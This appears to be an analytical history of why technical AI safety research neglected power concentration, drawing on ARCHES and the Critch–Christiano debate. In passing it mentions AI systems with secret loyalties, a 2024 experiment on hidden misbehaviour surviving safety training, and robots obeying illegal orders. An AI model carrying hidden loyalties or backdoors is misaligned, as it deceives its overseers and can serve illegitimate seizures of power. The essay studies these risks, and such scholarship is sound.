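Not everyone in technical safety accepted that aligning one system with its user was the main task. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* examined 29 research directions that might help to prevent human extinction. It sorted them by how many people and how many AI systems were involved, from "single/single delegation", in which one person or organisation gives a task to one system, to "multi/multi delegation", in which many people or organisations rely on many systems.

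Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on one human and one AI. They suggested that this was because the case was conceptually simpler, and because getting AI to do what even one person wants was still difficult in many domains. But they doubted that the world would stay so simple, because once someone had a powerful system that followed instructions, outsiders would want a share of control, its creators might quarrel about how to use it, and rivals would try to copy it. Twelve of their 29 research directions concerned one human and one AI system, and the other 17 involved several humans, several systems, or both.

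Critch and Krueger gave an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether this needed technical work in advance. On the optimistic view, people could coordinate by ordinary political means, as they did when they agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, technology could advance faster than people could learn to manage it, as it did in the First World War. Critch and Krueger did not predict which view would prove right, but thought it wise to prepare technical solutions before anyone needed them.

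To show how disruptive such a change could be, they imagined that within ten years half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. They wrote that this could lead to a proliferation of attempts to seize political or economic power by destructive means. They mentioned this possibility only in passing, though it is close to the concern of 2025.

Critch and Krueger's definitions also made power concentration a marginal topic. They focused on extinction because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They therefore called an unstoppable AI system "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive it. A system that let one family rule the world forever but kept humanity alive would not count as misaligned. They wrote that leaving out other harms was not a judgement about how important those harms were.

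They also treated any sufficiently unified institution as a single human. An army under one commander could count as one "human" giving orders to one AI system, so research on single/single delegation would help the commander get what he wants. That research would not address whether he should have that much power, because that question concerns people other than the commander and the system.

Critch went further in his essay that November, judging existing areas of AI research by how much they might reduce existential risk. He wrote that he had formed these views mostly while working on ARCHES. He rated computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, much more highly than Christiano did. Christiano quoted him as calling contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety". Critch considered only topics that groups of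 people were already working on, so a subject hardly anyone studied, such as secret loyalties, could not have appeared on his list.

Critch and Christiano disagreed about what companies do with safer technology. Critch thought that companies roughly follow a threshold, releasing a product as soon as its reliability reaches, say, 90 out of 100. Better research then brings the release forward but doesn't make the released product more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. If a company needs reliability and speed to add up to 150, a gain of ten points in reliability may lead it to release a system that scores 90 and 60 instead of 80 and 70. The public then gets a safer system. The value of technical safety research therefore depends partly on the incentives of the companies that use it, and few technical researchers studied those incentives.

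They also disagreed about power. Critch objected to using aligned AI to govern other powerful technologies because he thought this essentially meant "aiming to take over the world in the name of making it safer". Christiano also opposed such takeovers, but pointed out that aligned AI could instead help people negotiate and draft agreements. He expected existing companies and governments to use aligned AI much as they use other tools, and thought AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies.

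Critch replied that giving everyone a more obedient and capable assistant would not automatically make society healthier. He wanted AI that serves its user and also fits into society, meaning that other people can see what it is doing and that it is fair. He thought problems of this sort were the most likely source of existential catastrophe, and said that Dafoe and his colleagues would call them "structural risk". So at least one technical researcher used an idea from the Oxford governance texts to criticise his own field's priorities.

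Daniel Filan objected that Critch was too ready to assume that public demands for accountability are legitimate. Large companies, for instance, may capture their regulator and use strict rules to keep out competitors. Filan nevertheless thought that letting more people make demands on AI companies would probably reduce existential risk. He then apologised for making political comments, which he saw no way to avoid. Krueger's later remark that harms short of extinction easily become "too political" suggests that this discomfort was not unusual. Because nobody defends anonymous hackers, such discomfort would discourage work on them less than work on presidents and chief executives.

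### Employers and grants

Money plausibly kept researchers from studying power. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had three authors at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. Two years later, Dafoe named six organisations doing AI safety work, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Showing that customers could misuse a model helps a company avoid a scandal, but an employee who studies how the chief executive could misuse it may put their job at risk.

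Dafoe made this argument more generally when he wrote that questions are more likely to be neglected if answering them does not "directly and exclusively contribute to an actor's profit or power". A company can profit from making its AI more reliable, but if it studies how to stop AI companies from becoming too powerful, most of the benefit goes to others.

This explanation fits the contrast between misuse and power very well, but several other explanations fit too, so the fit is only weak evidence. The affiliations show that companies had an opportunity to influence what researchers studied, but not that a manager rejected a project on power or that a researcher decided not to propose one.

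The available testimony about funding is about public grants. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that scientists asking for public money had spent 50 years describing how their work would benefit society, and knew that mentioning possible harm could lose them the grant. He thought this was changing by 2020, when NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the negative effects of their work. But the pressure to avoid mentioning harm would have discouraged research on misuse as much as research on power.

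Critch and Krueger worked at universities and still made extinction their subject, so independence from AI companies did not guarantee attention to power. It is also unclear why a company would object to research on coups by presidents or generals, unless it hoped for government contracts. Employment therefore better explains why researchers neglected power grabs by company executives than why they neglected those by presidents. Some companies also eventually acted against their apparent interest, as when Anthropic told Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize illegitimate power.

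A fairer test would compare how much company employees and independent researchers with similar skills wrote about power. Accounts from people who had proposed research on power to their employers would be even better evidence.

### Too early to test?

Critch and Krueger accepted that the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten humanity's existence. Some computer scientists asked Critch how he could worry about extinction when robots could not yet tie knots or fold laundry. He estimated, very roughly, that at least 30 per cent of the researchers he might meet at NeurIPS now acknowledged the risk in some way, compared with almost none six years earlier. If researchers' interest follows what AI can do, they should have taken up misuse before power, since criminals could use AI to write messages and forge images long before anyone could use it to replace an army.

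However, people studied superintelligence even though existing AI was weak. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and existential safety, dates the first formal work to the 2000s, when researchers began to use tools such as decision theory to reason about superintelligent systems without having any to experiment on. Others could have used similar methods to ask how to design an AI system that no single person can command.

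Timing also doesn't explain the neglect of surveillance, since face recognition already worked well in 2018. It is a more convincing explanation for secret loyalties, because the language models of 2018 were much too weak for a realistic version of the 2024 experiment on whether safety training removes hidden misbehaviour. In this case, timing and the form of the problem are nearly the same explanation, because better AI turned a question about the future into one researchers could test.

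### A reasonable specialisation?

Some of the neglect may have been sensible. Dafoe had advised researchers to choose questions that suited their skills and interests. Christiano considered improving institutions "one of the most important things to do for making the world better", and he ranked making AI better at tasks that help guide society well among the most important kinds of research besides alignment. But he did not think computer scientists were the best people to do either.

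Suppose a computer scientist can answer either four questions about alignment or one about coups in a year, while a political scientist can answer three about coups and none about alignment. Together they answer seven questions if each keeps to their own subject, but only four if the computer scientist switches to coups. Alignment research can also help indirectly with problems of power, for example through methods for finding hidden objectives.

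This is a good defence of the individual researchers, particularly in 2018, when the field was tiny and few people knew how to work on alignment. It defends the field as a whole only if the political scientist studies coups. If she studies trade wars instead, nobody answers the questions about coups, and one answer about them from the computer scientist may be worth more than his fourth about alignment. Something like this seems to have happened, since even GovAI published very little on seizures of power.

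Some questions also needed both political scientists and computer scientists. Finding out whether an army's robots would obey an illegal order requires knowing which orders plotters give and how to test the robots. A political scientist working alone might describe the danger but be unable to test a machine for it, and a computer scientist might test the machine thoroughly for other faults without checking whether it would obey the wrong person.
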